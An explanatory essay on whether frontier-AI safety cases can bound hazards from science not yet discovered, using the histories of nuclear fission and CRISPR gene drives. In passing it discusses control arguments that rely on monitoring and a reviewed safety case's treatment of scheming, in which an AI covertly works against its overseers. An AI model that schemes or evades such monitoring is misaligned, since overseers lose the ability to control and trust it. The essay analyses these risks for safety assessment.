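# Can safety cases bound hazards from scientific discoveries not yet made?

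## What is a safety case, and what counts as an undiscovered hazard?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, offshore rigs and railways write safety cases to obtain licences. Since about 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have tried to adapt the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safety case addresses hazards, which are conditions or capabilities that can lead to harm. In practice, these are hazards that somebody has already identified. But some of the harms people fear from advanced AI, such as new kinds of weapons, might depend on science that nobody has done yet.

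### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers commonly divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of an object. Evidence is an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes a fact. The argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim.

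In a safety case for an aircraft's control system, the top claim is that the system is acceptably safe. This is too broad to test directly, so engineers break it into smaller claims about components, processes and operating conditions. One of these might be that the pilot keeps control of the aircraft if any single flight computer fails. The evidence might be tests in which engineers switched off each computer in turn. The engineers then have to explain why those tests support the claim, and they would assume, among other things, that a computer failing in flight behaves like one that has been switched off. A good reviewer would object that a computer can also fail by sending wrong commands.

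*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds two more parts to a safety case: the objectives that the system must meet and the scope within which the argument holds. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. A checklist of good practice or a set of test reports is not a safety case, because neither explains why the system's risk is acceptable.

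Engineers usually begin a safety case by defining which equipment it covers, who operates it, and in what environment. They then list the hazards. In failure mode and effects analysis, a common technique for this, they go through the components one by one and work out how each could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back to the failures that could combine to cause it. For each hazard, they then argue that something controls it, such as a backup component, a physical barrier or an operating procedure.

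*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applies this order to AI in six steps. Developers first define the whole deployed system, including the people and ordinary software around the models, and the setting in which it will run. Second, they turn the vague claim that the system "won't cause a catastrophe" into specific outcomes to rule out, such as the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leaving the company's servers. They then justify their assumptions about the setting, split the system into subsystems, and assess whether each subsystem could cause one of the listed outcomes alone. Finally, they assess whether subsystems could cause one together. Every step after the second depends on the second step's list of outcomes and the threat models attached to it. A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by which route, and how the system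 would contribute.

### Arguments for the safety of frontier AI

Clymer and colleagues also sorted the possible arguments into four types, and much of the current vocabulary comes from theirs. An inability argument is that the AI could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even unmonitored. A control argument is that the AI might cause the harm if unrestricted, but measures such as monitoring will prevent it. A trustworthiness argument is that the AI could cause the harm as deployed, but won't because it reliably behaves as intended. A deference argument relies on the assurances of AI advisers that have themselves earned trust. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through the four types in roughly this order as their systems became more powerful. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026) uses a shorter hierarchy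 of inability, control and alignment, the last corresponding roughly to trustworthiness.

Safety cases use capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, mainly in the inability argument. A red team, whose job is to attack the system, lists strategies by which users or the AI itself could cause an unacceptable outcome. For each strategy, it designs a proxy task such that a model that can't do the task can't carry out the strategy either. The developers then fine-tune the model on the task, for instance by training it further on human demonstrations, so that a failure will reflect a real lack of ability and not just a badly worded prompt. If the model still fails, and the developers can show that it will keep failing for as long as it is deployed, the argument is nearly complete.

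It also needs the premise that the red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as the users and the AI systems are. Clymer and colleagues admit that this could be difficult to justify, because a red team is unlikely to consider every strategy. For example, testers will probably miss the best scaffolding (software wrapped around a model to extend what it can do) for a given task. They suggest that developers either argue that such advances will be small, or watch for them and reassess. The same difficulty applies beyond scaffolding. A proxy task tests an ability that matters to some strategy a person has thought of, so a low score is evidence about that strategy and others that need the same ability.

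The sample case in Buhl and colleagues has the same structure. Its central claim is that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. This claim is broken down into a set of capability red lines, drawn up in consultation with experts, and evaluation results are used as evidence that the model crosses none of them. Buhl and colleagues offer the case only as an illustration and do not vouch for its soundness, even for near-term systems. Its stated scope allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding, and for a limited amount of further training, after which the developer must write a new case. These allowances cover changes in the model but not in what the rest of the world knows, although a new result in chemistry could make an unchanged model more dangerous by giving its existing skills a new use.

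### Where safety cases stand today

Safety cases are well established outside AI. They spread after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics argued that fixed design rules did not push companies to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. Buhl and colleagues describe how regulators in the nuclear, petrochemical and rail industries must approve a safety case before licensing a facility. Most practitioners think the method works, but there is little empirical evidence either way, and critics say it can produce a false sense of assurance. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson, cited by Clymer and colleagues, warned that safety arguments often omit important threats and that evaluators may not notice.

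*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still calls the debate over safety cases for frontier AI "nascent". Most leading developers began with a frontier safety policy, a looser, company-wide plan for keeping the risks of their models acceptable. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, counted twelve such policies. They typically set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. A safety case covers one system, and it has to defend the thresholds as well as show that the system falls below them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in 2024 that arguments from capability evaluations were enough for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, because models at the time lacked the necessary abilities. It added that nobody could yet build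 a full safety case for much more advanced models.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and concedes that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to match, because new complexity emerges at each new level of AI capability.

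*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedures for reviewing a safety case. Another team member must write a dissent, looking for flaws in the safety argument and estimating the risk independently. The training team must answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, and OpenAI wants plans ready for suspending every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case. OpenAI was still putting these measures in place when it published them.

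The written dissent is a sensible answer to Leveson's worry because it gives somebody the job of finding what the safety case left out. However, it still draws on what people know when they write it. The monitoring rules have a similar limit because, by Bu's account, they call for systems that reliably catch known types of misbehaviour. The guidelines as a whole address models that act against their developers' intentions during training, which is a different problem from a model that helps somebody use a discovery not yet made.

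### Limits on probability and limits on damage

To cover a hazard, a safety case has to bound it, which means justifying an upper limit on the probability of a harm or on its size. A case can do one without the other. In the sample case in Buhl and colleagues, a risk is unacceptable if the system has a chance of 1 in 10 million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Clymer and colleagues mention a threshold of 0.1% over the period of deployment. Both figures are illustrations, and for a one-year deployment they differ by a factor of ten thousand.

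Both limit only the probability of an event, not its severity. At a probability of 1 in 10 million a year, an event that kills 1,000 people adds 0.0001 expected deaths a year, while one that kills a billion adds 100. This is why Clymer and colleagues recommend lower thresholds for more extreme outcomes, as aviation authorities already do with tables that combine likelihood and severity.

A bound on consequences does not require a complete list of causes, which makes it attractive where some causes may be unknown. If a store holds one tonne of TNT, an explosion there can release about 4.2 gigajoules of energy, even if it is set off by something nobody has thought of. The bound still depends on the chemistry of TNT and on the store really holding one tonne. A similar limit is hard to find for a general-purpose AI model, because anyone with an account may be able to ask it about almost any subject,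 and the model has no obvious equivalent to the fixed quantity of TNT.

### Three degrees of ignorance

Safety assessors can be ignorant about a hazard in different ways, and the history of the RSA encryption system illustrates three. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised RSA in 1977. It protects messages by relying on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers (finding the primes that multiply to give them). Anyone who could factor such numbers quickly could read the messages.

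In 1977 mathematicians could already ask whether an ordinary computer could factor large numbers quickly, but they did not know the answer. A safety case can partly address a known but unanswered question like this by including an explicit assumption that no fast method exists and naming the kind of result that would overturn it.

The same assessor in 1977 could not have listed an attack by quantum computer. Physicists first described computers that calculate with quantum states in the early 1980s, and Peter Shor showed only in 1994 that a large enough one could factor numbers quickly. Until then nobody had conceived of the mechanism, so an assessor had no assumption to write down and no particular result to watch for.

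After Shor's paper, the mechanism for breaking RSA was public, but no machine existed that could run it on numbers of the size RSA uses. The remaining work was engineering, and assessors could follow its progress and plan a replacement for RSA. RSA was the same system in 1995 as in 1977, but a claim that it was safe meant something different at each date because the knowledge behind the claim had changed. A claim's knowledge date is the date whose science the claim takes as given.

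An undiscovered hazard is one whose mechanism depends on scientific knowledge that nobody has at the time of the assessment. This includes hazards that depend on a known open question and hazards whose mechanism nobody has conceived, but not hazards that need only further engineering. Whether a safety case can bound the dangers of future science depends mostly on whether it can bound hazards with unconceived mechanisms, because an assessor can at least name an open question.

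AI safety cases also face ignorance about what the model can do, which is easy to confuse with ignorance of undiscovered science. Lee and colleagues point out that classical safety cases assume engineers have analysed all the hazards, whereas developers discover an AI model's capabilities only after training it. More testing can reduce this ignorance about the model. But testing a model against known dangers will not reveal a mechanism unknown to science, unless the tests lead somebody to discover it.

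A case built around a list of hazards has trouble at exactly this point, and a little arithmetic shows why. Call the listed hazards H₁ to Hₙ, and let U stand for harm by any route not on the list. Then

P(harm) ≤ P(H₁) + P(H₂) + … + P(Hₙ) + P(U).

Suppose the target probability of harm is 1 in 10 million a year, and the developers list twenty hazards and show that each has a probability of at most 1 in a billion a year. Together, the listed hazards account for up to a fifth of the target. To meet the target, the developers must also show that all unlisted hazards combined would cause harm less than about once in 12 million years. The twenty analyses do not show this, however careful they are. Physicists had used high-voltage vacuum tubes for some two decades before Wilhelm Röntgen found in 1895 that the tubes gave off X-rays. A hazard list from 1890 could have been right about electric shock,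 fire and broken glass and still have missed the radiation.

Safety engineers have ways to search for missing hazards and to record their doubts, and some safeguards, such as cutting a machine off from outside networks, work against many routes to harm at once, including some that nobody listed. A safety case can also try to avoid listing hazards by showing that every route to harm requires some ability that the model lacks. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* shows how much such an argument has to prove. Its review of a safety case called RobotCorp notes "surprise" at one branch of the argument, which held that harm from scheming, where an AI covertly works against its overseers, cannot arise in a model that lacks stealth and situational awareness. The branch had not proved that every route to harm requires those abilities. Elsewhere, the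 RobotCorp case compensated by breaking the risk down route by route and adding controls. That method is not available for an undiscovered hazard, because nobody can yet say what the route is or which abilities it would take.

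## How long did past discoveries take to become dangerous capabilities?

A discovery is rarely dangerous when first published. People still have to notice what it makes possible, find a practical way to do it, and build what they need. If a safety case left out a hazard because the science behind it did not yet exist, this delay is the time available to revise the case.

The discovery-to-capability gap is the time from an enabling discovery to the first working demonstration of the dangerous capability. The recognition interval runs from the discovery to the first practical proposal for turning it into that capability, and the engineering interval runs from that proposal to the demonstration.

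The records for nuclear fission and CRISPR gene drives are good enough to date these steps to within a few weeks. Fission is the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei, the process behind the atomic bomb. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that is passed to more than the normal share of offspring, so it can spread through a wild population. CRISPR is the gene-editing method that made such drives easy to target at a chosen DNA sequence.

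### Szilard's chain reaction

Physicists had known since about 1903 that atoms hold far more energy than chemical fuels. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) traces the decades of speculation about releasing it, but nobody had a method. James Chadwick's discovery of the neutron in 1932 gave physicists a better tool, because neutrons carry no electric charge and can enter a nucleus without being repelled.

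In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed talk of using atomic energy as "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read the remark in a newspaper. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled realising soon afterwards that an element which gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one could sustain a chain reaction. One split nucleus would lead to two more, then four, and so on. After 80 doublings the reaction would involve about 10²⁴ nuclei, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium.

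The exact date of Szilard's idea for a nuclear chain reaction is uncertain. Atomic Archive, an online history collection, quotes Szilard dating it to October 1933, while the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear energy chronology* lists it under 1934. The written record begins on 12 March 1934, when Szilard filed the first of several British patent applications. His draft specification, *Transmutation of chemical elements*, includes an equation for how thick a shell of material must be to sustain the reaction.

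Szilard had not found an element that could sustain a chain reaction. The draft mentioned uranium and thorium as elements whose nuclei might break apart and release energy, but his favourite candidate was beryllium, which looked unstable only because the published mass of helium was wrong. He could not interest other physicists in searching all 92 known elements. He assigned the chain-reaction patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

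By then physicists in Rome were already splitting uranium without knowing it. Enrico Fermi's group began bombarding uranium with neutrons in the spring of 1934, hoping to make element 93, the element after uranium, and published its first results on 10 May. Segrè, who was a member of the group, described in *The Discovery of Nuclear Fission* (1989) how close it came to detecting fission. In one experiment they covered the uranium with thin aluminium foil to block its ordinary radiation. The foil also blocked the fragments of split nuclei, which would have produced huge pulses in the detector. Segrè was not sure that the group would have understood the pulses. He had heard that a Swiss team saw them and blamed a faulty detector.

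The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested the right answer that September. She wrote that under neutron bombardment "it is conceivable that the nucleus breaks up into several large fragments" (reprinted in Physics Today's *Ida Noddack*, 2016), but she did not test the idea. The groups in Rome, Berlin and Paris all knew her article. According to Segrè, any of them could easily have found fission in 1935 if they had grasped the article's importance.

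For more than four years, Szilard had a use for an element that multiplies neutrons, and laboratories in several countries were bombarding uranium, but nobody realized that uranium was such an element. Szilard eventually tested indium, another candidate, and found that it would not work either. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw his patent. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann's paper reporting the fission of uranium is dated the following day.

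### From barium to a bomb proposal

Hahn and Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, believed that neutrons were turning uranium into radium. Radium behaves much like barium, so they used barium to carry the supposed radium through their chemical separations. They then tried to separate the two but could not, because the supposed radium was barium. A barium nucleus is little more than half as heavy as a uranium nucleus, and no reaction known at the time could remove so much of a nucleus at once.

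*Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons* (Meitner and Frisch, 1939) explained how a uranium nucleus can split. Lise Meitner, Hahn's long-standing collaborator, had fled to Sweden, where she and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out the explanation over Christmas. They compared a heavy nucleus to a drop of liquid. Surface tension holds a drop together, but the electric charge in a uranium nucleus works against it and leaves the nucleus barely stable. An extra neutron can make the nucleus wobble until it divides, and the two halves fly apart with about 200 million electronvolts of energy, some 20 million times what a molecule of TNT releases.

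A bomb or a reactor also needed the splitting nucleus to give off spare neutrons, and several groups raced to find out whether it did. *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons in the Interaction of Slow Neutrons* (1939) reports a test at Columbia University in which Szilard and Zinn placed 2.3 kilograms of uranium oxide near a source of slow neutrons and a detector for fast ones. They counted about 50 pulses a minute, but only about 5 when they shielded the uranium with a sheet of cadmium, which absorbs slow neutrons. They attributed the difference to fast neutrons from fission. A second detector, lined with uranium, let them estimate that about 800,000 nuclei were splitting every minute. After correcting for the neutrons the first detector would miss, they estimated that each fission released about two neutrons.

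The physicists called their estimate of the neutrons released per fission rough, and the true figure is about 2.5. The American Institute of Physics dates the Columbia experiments to 15 March 1939 and a parallel experiment in Paris to 8 March. Less than three months after the Berlin paper, physicists had found the element that Szilard had been looking for since 1933.

Many of them thought of bombs even sooner. Badash and colleagues report that Szilard raised the possibility with the banker Lewis Strauss on 25 January 1939. Philip Morrison, then a graduate student at Berkeley, later summed up his first reaction as "Bombs." By 11 February a popular science magazine had connected fission with explosives. But nobody yet had a plausible way to make a bomb. In February Niels Bohr proposed that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, a rare form that makes up 0.7% of the natural metal. It is chemically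 identical to the rest of the uranium, which makes it very hard to separate. In April Bohr told colleagues at Princeton that a bomb was out of the question, because it "would take the entire efforts of a country". Szilard was imagining a weapon that would probably be too heavy for an aircraft and would have to travel by boat.

The practical proposal came from Frisch, by then in Birmingham, and his host there, Rudolf Peierls. Peierls had published a formula, without numerical values, for the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. According to Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Frisch asked in about February 1940 what would happen with a large lump of pure uranium-235. They roughly estimated that 600 grams would be enough to sustain a chain reaction. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, told the British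 government that a "super-bomb" could match 1,000 tons of dynamite and probably destroy the centre of a big city.

The modern figure for the critical mass of uranium-235 is about 46 kilograms, so Frisch and Peierls's estimate was too low by a factor of more than 70. They had overestimated how readily a fast neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus. Reed's earlier paper, *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), still judges the analysis "fundamentally sound". The mistake may even have helped British uranium research continue. According to Badash and colleagues, the research was in danger of ending before the required quantity fell from tons to kilograms, and a plant to separate 46 kilograms would have been harder to justify to a country at war.

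The American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942* gives February 1940 as the date the two men finished, while other sources give March. With a date of mid-March, the recognition interval is 15 months.

The split between the recognition and engineering intervals depends on what counts as a practical proposal. Two Hamburg chemists wrote to the German War Office about a nuclear explosive on 24 April 1939. If their letter counts, the recognition interval shrinks to four months and the engineering interval grows to 75 months, with the total unchanged. The memorandum is the better marker because it named a material, estimated how much a bomb would need and suggested how to obtain it.

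### Building the bomb

The engineering interval, from the memorandum to the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, lasted 64 months. Persuading governments to pursue the bomb took much of that time. A British committee did not recommend a large bomb project until July 1941, and the Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events* dates President Roosevelt's approval of production to 19 January 1942, 22 months after the memorandum and about a third of the way through the interval. Fermi's group, now in Chicago, ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December 1942, and the test followed 31 months later.

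Bohr had been right about how much effort a bomb would take. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak and cost about two billion dollars. With peacetime budgets, the same work might have taken decades.

The engineering interval also included new science. The Trinity bomb used plutonium, which chemists at Berkeley identified only in February 1941, almost a year after Frisch and Peierls wrote their memorandum. Plutonium can be made in a reactor and separated from uranium chemically, which avoids having to separate uranium isotopes. A uranium bomb of the kind the memorandum described first exploded over Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, three weeks after Trinity, so measuring to that bomb instead hardly changes the interval. Still, an observer in 1940 who believed that only engineering remained would not have predicted the design of the first bomb to explode.

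### How a gene drive spreads

Most animals carry two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent, and pass on one at random. A gene on only one copy therefore reaches about half the offspring. A homing gene drive changes this by cutting the partner chromosome at the matching spot. The cell repairs the cut using the intact chromosome as a template, which copies the drive across. An animal that inherited one copy of the drive then has two in the cells that produce its eggs or sperm, so nearly all of its offspring inherit the drive.

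A simple model shows how fast this works. Suppose that copying always succeeds, the animals mate at random and the drive does them no harm. An ordinary copy of the gene then survives only when its partner is also an ordinary copy. If the ordinary version makes up a share w of all copies in one generation, its share in the next is w². Starting with 1% drive and 99% ordinary, the ordinary share after n generations is

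0.99^(2ⁿ).

The ordinary version still makes up 53% after six generations, but only 0.6% after nine. A normal gene with no effect on survival would stay at around 1% over the same period.

Most researchers in the field want to use gene drives against malaria, either to make mosquitoes unable to carry the parasite or to reduce mosquito numbers. The ability to spread through a population that makes drives useful also makes them hazardous. A drive can cross borders without anyone's consent, its makers may not be able to recall it, and a drive that reduces fertility could in principle wipe out a population that people or ecosystems depend on.

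### From Burt's proposal to the fruit flies

The idea is older than CRISPR. Chris Curtis, a British geneticist, suggested in 1968 that rearranged chromosomes could spread useful genes through insect pests. Austin Burt of Imperial College London proposed the modern version in 2003 in *Site-specific selfish genes as tools for the control and genetic engineering of natural populations*. Burt pointed out that some natural genes in yeast and other microbes copy themselves through DNA cutting and repair. He calculated that if biologists could redirect such a gene to chosen sites in another species, it could eradicate a population in fewer than 20 generations.

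Retargeting a homing endonuclease was hard, because each natural enzyme cuts at its own DNA sequence and changing that target meant redesigning the protein. Nikolai Windbichler and colleagues (2011), in *A synthetic homing endonuclease-based gene drive system in the human malaria mosquito*, avoided the problem by first putting the enzyme's usual target into laboratory mosquitoes. The drive then spread through their caged populations, but it could not have spread in the wild, because wild mosquitoes lacked the target.

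Martin Jinek and colleagues removed the obstacle in a paper published online on 28 June 2012. They were studying how bacteria defend themselves against viruses. One bacterial protein, Cas9, cuts DNA that matches a short strand of RNA it carries. They showed in a test tube that they could choose where Cas9 cuts by changing the RNA. They saw at once that the method could be valuable for gene editing, but did not discuss gene drives. In January 2013 other groups reported that the method worked in human cells.

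Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at Harvard described how to combine CRISPR with Burt's idea in *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations*, published on 17 July 2014. The recognition interval was therefore 25 months. Esvelt has said that he had the idea in 2013 and consulted others before publishing, so the interval before he privately recognized the possibility was shorter.

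Demonstrations followed quickly. A Harvard group that included Esvelt posted results in yeast in January 2015. Valentino Gantz and Ethan Bier of the University of California, San Diego, published results in fruit flies on 19 March 2015 in *The mutagenic chain reaction*. They had engineered a mutation that turns flies yellow so that it copied itself from one chromosome to the other, and about 97% of the offspring showed it. The paper appeared eight months after Esvelt's proposal, but the journalist John Bohannon reported in *Science* that the yellow flies had hatched on 28 December 2014, five months after the proposal.

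Before the end of 2015, two teams then reported CRISPR drives in mosquito species that carry malaria, and both drives passed to nearly all offspring. But in 2017 Andrew Hammond and colleagues reported that one of these drives spread at first and then declined over 25 generations, as mutated sequences that the drive could not cut took over. In September 2018 Kyros Kyrou and colleagues described a drive aimed at a sequence that tolerates hardly any mutation. It spread through two caged populations and eliminated both within 7 to 11 generations.

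The field then moved slowly towards trials. Target Malaria, a research consortium, had released modified mosquitoes without a gene drive in Burkina Faso and hoped eventually to release mosquitoes with one, but the government halted its work in August 2025. That December, a team working in Tanzania reported modified mosquitoes that suppressed malaria parasites taken from local patients. The modification could spread if paired with a drive. At the start of 2026, nobody had reported releasing a CRISPR gene drive into the wild.

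### The two gaps side by side

| | Nuclear fission | CRISPR gene drives |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier conception | Szilard, September 1933 | Burt, May 2003 |
| Enabling discovery | Hahn and Strassmann, 22 December 1938 | Jinek and colleagues, 28 June 2012 |
| Practical proposal | Frisch and Peierls, about mid-March 1940 | Esvelt and colleagues, 17 July 2014 |
| Working demonstration | Trinity test, 16 July 1945 | Gantz and Bier's fruit flies, 19 March 2015 |
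| Recognition interval | 15 months | 25 months |
| Engineering interval | 64 months | 8 months |
| Total gap | 79 months | 33 months |

The CRISPR gap was less than half as long as the fission gap, entirely because the engineering took less time. Recognition took longer for gene drives, even though Burt had published his idea openly and Szilard's patent was secret. The bomb required new industries to produce a few kilograms of material, while an ordinary genetics laboratory and two determined people were enough to produce the yellow flies. The efforts were much more unequal than the calendar times suggest, and the bomb's 64 months should not be read as the minimum for a project of that difficulty.

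Szilard conceived the capability 63 months before the discovery that enabled it, and Burt did so 110 months before. Each could also describe what was missing. Szilard needed an element that multiplies neutrons, and Burt needed a cutting enzyme that biologists could aim. An assessor could therefore have written down both hazards as open questions, although Szilard's guess about beryllium shows how poorly even the person who asked the question could predict the answer. Both answers came from people working on something else. Hahn and Strassmann were sorting out the chemistry of irradiated uranium, and Jinek and colleagues were studying bacterial immunity.

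### Moving the start and the finish

The totals of 79 and 33 months depend on which events mark the start and end of each period, and other reasonable choices give very different totals.

| From | To | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard's idea, September 1933 | Trinity test | 142 months |
| Fermi's first uranium results, May 1934 | Trinity test | 134 months |
| Hahn and Strassmann's paper, December 1938 | Chicago reactor, December 1942 | 47 months |
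| Roosevelt's approval, January 1942 | Trinity test | 42 months |
| Burt's proposal, May 2003 | Fruit flies | 142 months |
| Jinek and colleagues' paper, June 2012 | Collapse of caged mosquitoes, September 2018 | 75 months |

Both gaps are 142 months when measured from the first conception. This is a coincidence, and the gaps would have differed if Szilard had thought of the chain reaction a year later. But it shows how easily an analyst who is free to choose the dates can find a pattern in two cases.

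The time for fission could be counted from May 1934, because the experiment that produced it had already taken place. But everyone misread the result, so nobody could have built anything on it, and December 1938 is the better date for when the knowledge became available. The starting date for CRISPR is hard to choose for a similar reason. Japanese researchers noted its odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA in 1987, and counting from then would give nearly 28 years.

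The length of the gap also depends on which event counts as the finish. Trinity was a full-scale test of a weapon, while the fruit-fly paper described a drive in laboratory vials. The collapse of the caged mosquito populations is a closer match to Trinity, because it showed a drive doing what people fear. Measured to that collapse, the CRISPR gap is 75 months, almost as long as fission's 79. If the capability means altering a wild population, it had not been reached by the start of 2026, more than thirteen years after the discovery. But Windbichler and colleagues had a drive working in caged mosquitoes 14 months before Jinek's paper appeared. If that counts as the capability, CRISPR only made an existing capability far cheaper and easier to aim.

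The date at which a safety case should consider a discovery dangerous depends on the harm the case has to rule out. If it covers accidental escapes from a laboratory, it should use the date of the yellow flies, because laboratory flies carrying a gene drive can escape. A later date can be reasonable for a case that covers the deliberate elimination of a wild species.

### What studies of many discoveries find

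Researchers usually find longer delays in larger samples. In *Life Cycle of Translational Research for Medical Interventions*, Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2008) traced 32 medical interventions whose clinical studies had each been cited more than 1,000 times. The median time from an intervention's first description to its earliest highly cited study was 24 years, and the middle half of the sample took 14 to 44 years. The median is almost four times the fission gap and nearly nine times the CRISPR gap.

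Some of this difference comes from what they counted. A highly cited clinical study arrives long after the first evidence that a treatment works in an animal or a few patients. Treatments must also pass safety trials and ethical review, which a government in wartime or a careless laboratory may skip. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, a 2011 review by Zoë Morris, Steven Wooding and Jonathan Grant, describes a related problem. Several studies had put the average delay between health research and practice at 17 years, but they had used different start and end points, so their agreement meant little.

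Industrial studies found shorter delays. In 1991, Edwin Mansfield asked 76 large firms about new products that they would have developed much later, or not at all, without recent academic research. The average delay from the research to the product was about seven years, close to the fission gap. But Mansfield defined "recent" as within the previous 15 years, so the average excluded longer delays.

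*The Dual Frontier* (Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, 2017) traced citations between 4.8 million American patents and 32 million research articles, rather than relying on anyone's memory. It counted the citation links between each patent and the nearest article, and between each article and the nearest patent. About 80% of articles that had received any citations eventually connected to a patent, typically through two to four links. In a two-link chain, for example, a patent cites an article that cites an earlier article. Each link adds the time between one piece of work and the next, so the date of the last article before an invention is a poor guide to the age of the science the invention builds on. For a typical patent, there may be no single enabling discovery from which to measure the delay.

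None of these studies measured how long dangerous capabilities took to develop, so it is hard to know how far their figures apply. Weapons attract more money in wartime than most medical treatments ever do, which could speed their development. But few people want most of the harmful things that science makes possible, and those that nobody wants may never be developed.

### How famous cases mislead

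Anyone who picks cases by looking back from a known danger will leave out the discoveries that led nowhere. In a 2003 study, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues instead started with 101 articles from 1979 to 1983 in which basic scientists had claimed a clear medical promise, and checked what had happened two decades later. Only 27 of the technologies had reached a published randomised trial, five had been licensed, and one was in wide use. A history of that one technology would show a fairly direct path from laboratory to clinic and leave out the other hundred.

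Recent discoveries also skew estimates of the delay, because only those with short delays have had time to become dangerous. Suppose discoveries were spread evenly over the past 40 years, and each becomes dangerous after a delay equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 years. The true average delay is 50 years, but only a fifth of the discoveries would have become dangerous by today, after an average of about 13 years. An analyst who studied only those cases would underestimate the average delay by a factor of almost four.

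Famous cases are also biased toward speed, partly because fast developments make better stories than slow ones. Fission and CRISPR drives both moved fast, and their dates are easy to find because the key steps appeared in a handful of well-known papers. Chlorine gas took much longer. Carl Wilhelm Scheele produced it in 1774, and the German army first used it as a major weapon at Ypres in April 1915, about 140 years later. The chemistry had been familiar for generations, but by 1915 Germany also had a large chemical industry, a stalled war and people willing to try it.

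There is also some bias the other way, because a state that quickly turned a discovery into a weapon and kept it secret would not appear in any sample. But most of the known biases make the famous gaps shorter than typical ones, so neither 33 nor 79 months is a sound estimate of the average.

These examples can still refute an assumption that a safety case might make, that several years always separate a practical proposal from a working demonstration. One counterexample is enough, however the analyst found it. The sample safety case in Buhl and colleagues covers one year. A reviewer who read Esvelt's proposal in July 2014 and returned to the subject a year later would have found that the fruit-fly paper had been out for four months.

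## Can a hazard be foreseen before the science behind it exists?

Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction five years before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one, and Burt described gene drives nine years before CRISPR made them easy to aim. These cases suggest that people can see some hazards coming. But philosophers have offered reasons to doubt that anyone can foresee what science will find. Applied to safety cases, the argument runs:

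1. The mechanism of an undiscovered hazard depends on future scientific knowledge.
2. Nobody can predict future scientific knowledge by rational methods.
3. So nobody can describe the mechanism in advance.
4. Nobody can judge how likely or how large a harm is without describing its mechanism.
5. So nobody can bound an undiscovered hazard.

The first step of the argument is true by definition, so the argument depends on whether future knowledge is unpredictable and whether judging a risk requires knowing its mechanism.

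### Popper on predicting knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge by scientific methods. He was arguing against "historicism", his name for theories such as Marx's that claim to predict the course of history from laws of development. As McDonough (2021) explains in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, Popper reasoned that the course of history is unpredictable too, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it. McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who forecast mass starvation from the science of his day and could not have known what people would later learn about producing food.

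Popper found it convincing in itself that future knowledge is unpredictable. Anyone who could say today exactly what scientists will discover tomorrow would already know it, so it would not be tomorrow's discovery. He admitted that this was not a proof, but said he had one. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes him describing the proof as showing that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a "calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

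This reasoning is a strong argument against predicting a discovery in full, because anyone who predicts a theorem together with its proof has already proved it. But a mathematician who doesn't know the answer to a question can still expect colleagues to settle it within a decade. Popper also allowed conditional predictions, such as an economist's forecast that certain developments will follow under certain conditions.

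### Theories that nobody had thought of

Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among those they considered. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the American philosopher Kyle Stanford argued from the history of science that it often was not. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, gives the example of mechanics, where Aristotle's theory gave way to Descartes's, then Newton's, then today's. The evidence available under each theory also supported its successors, which nobody had yet conceived of. Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives and expects it to apply to present theories too.

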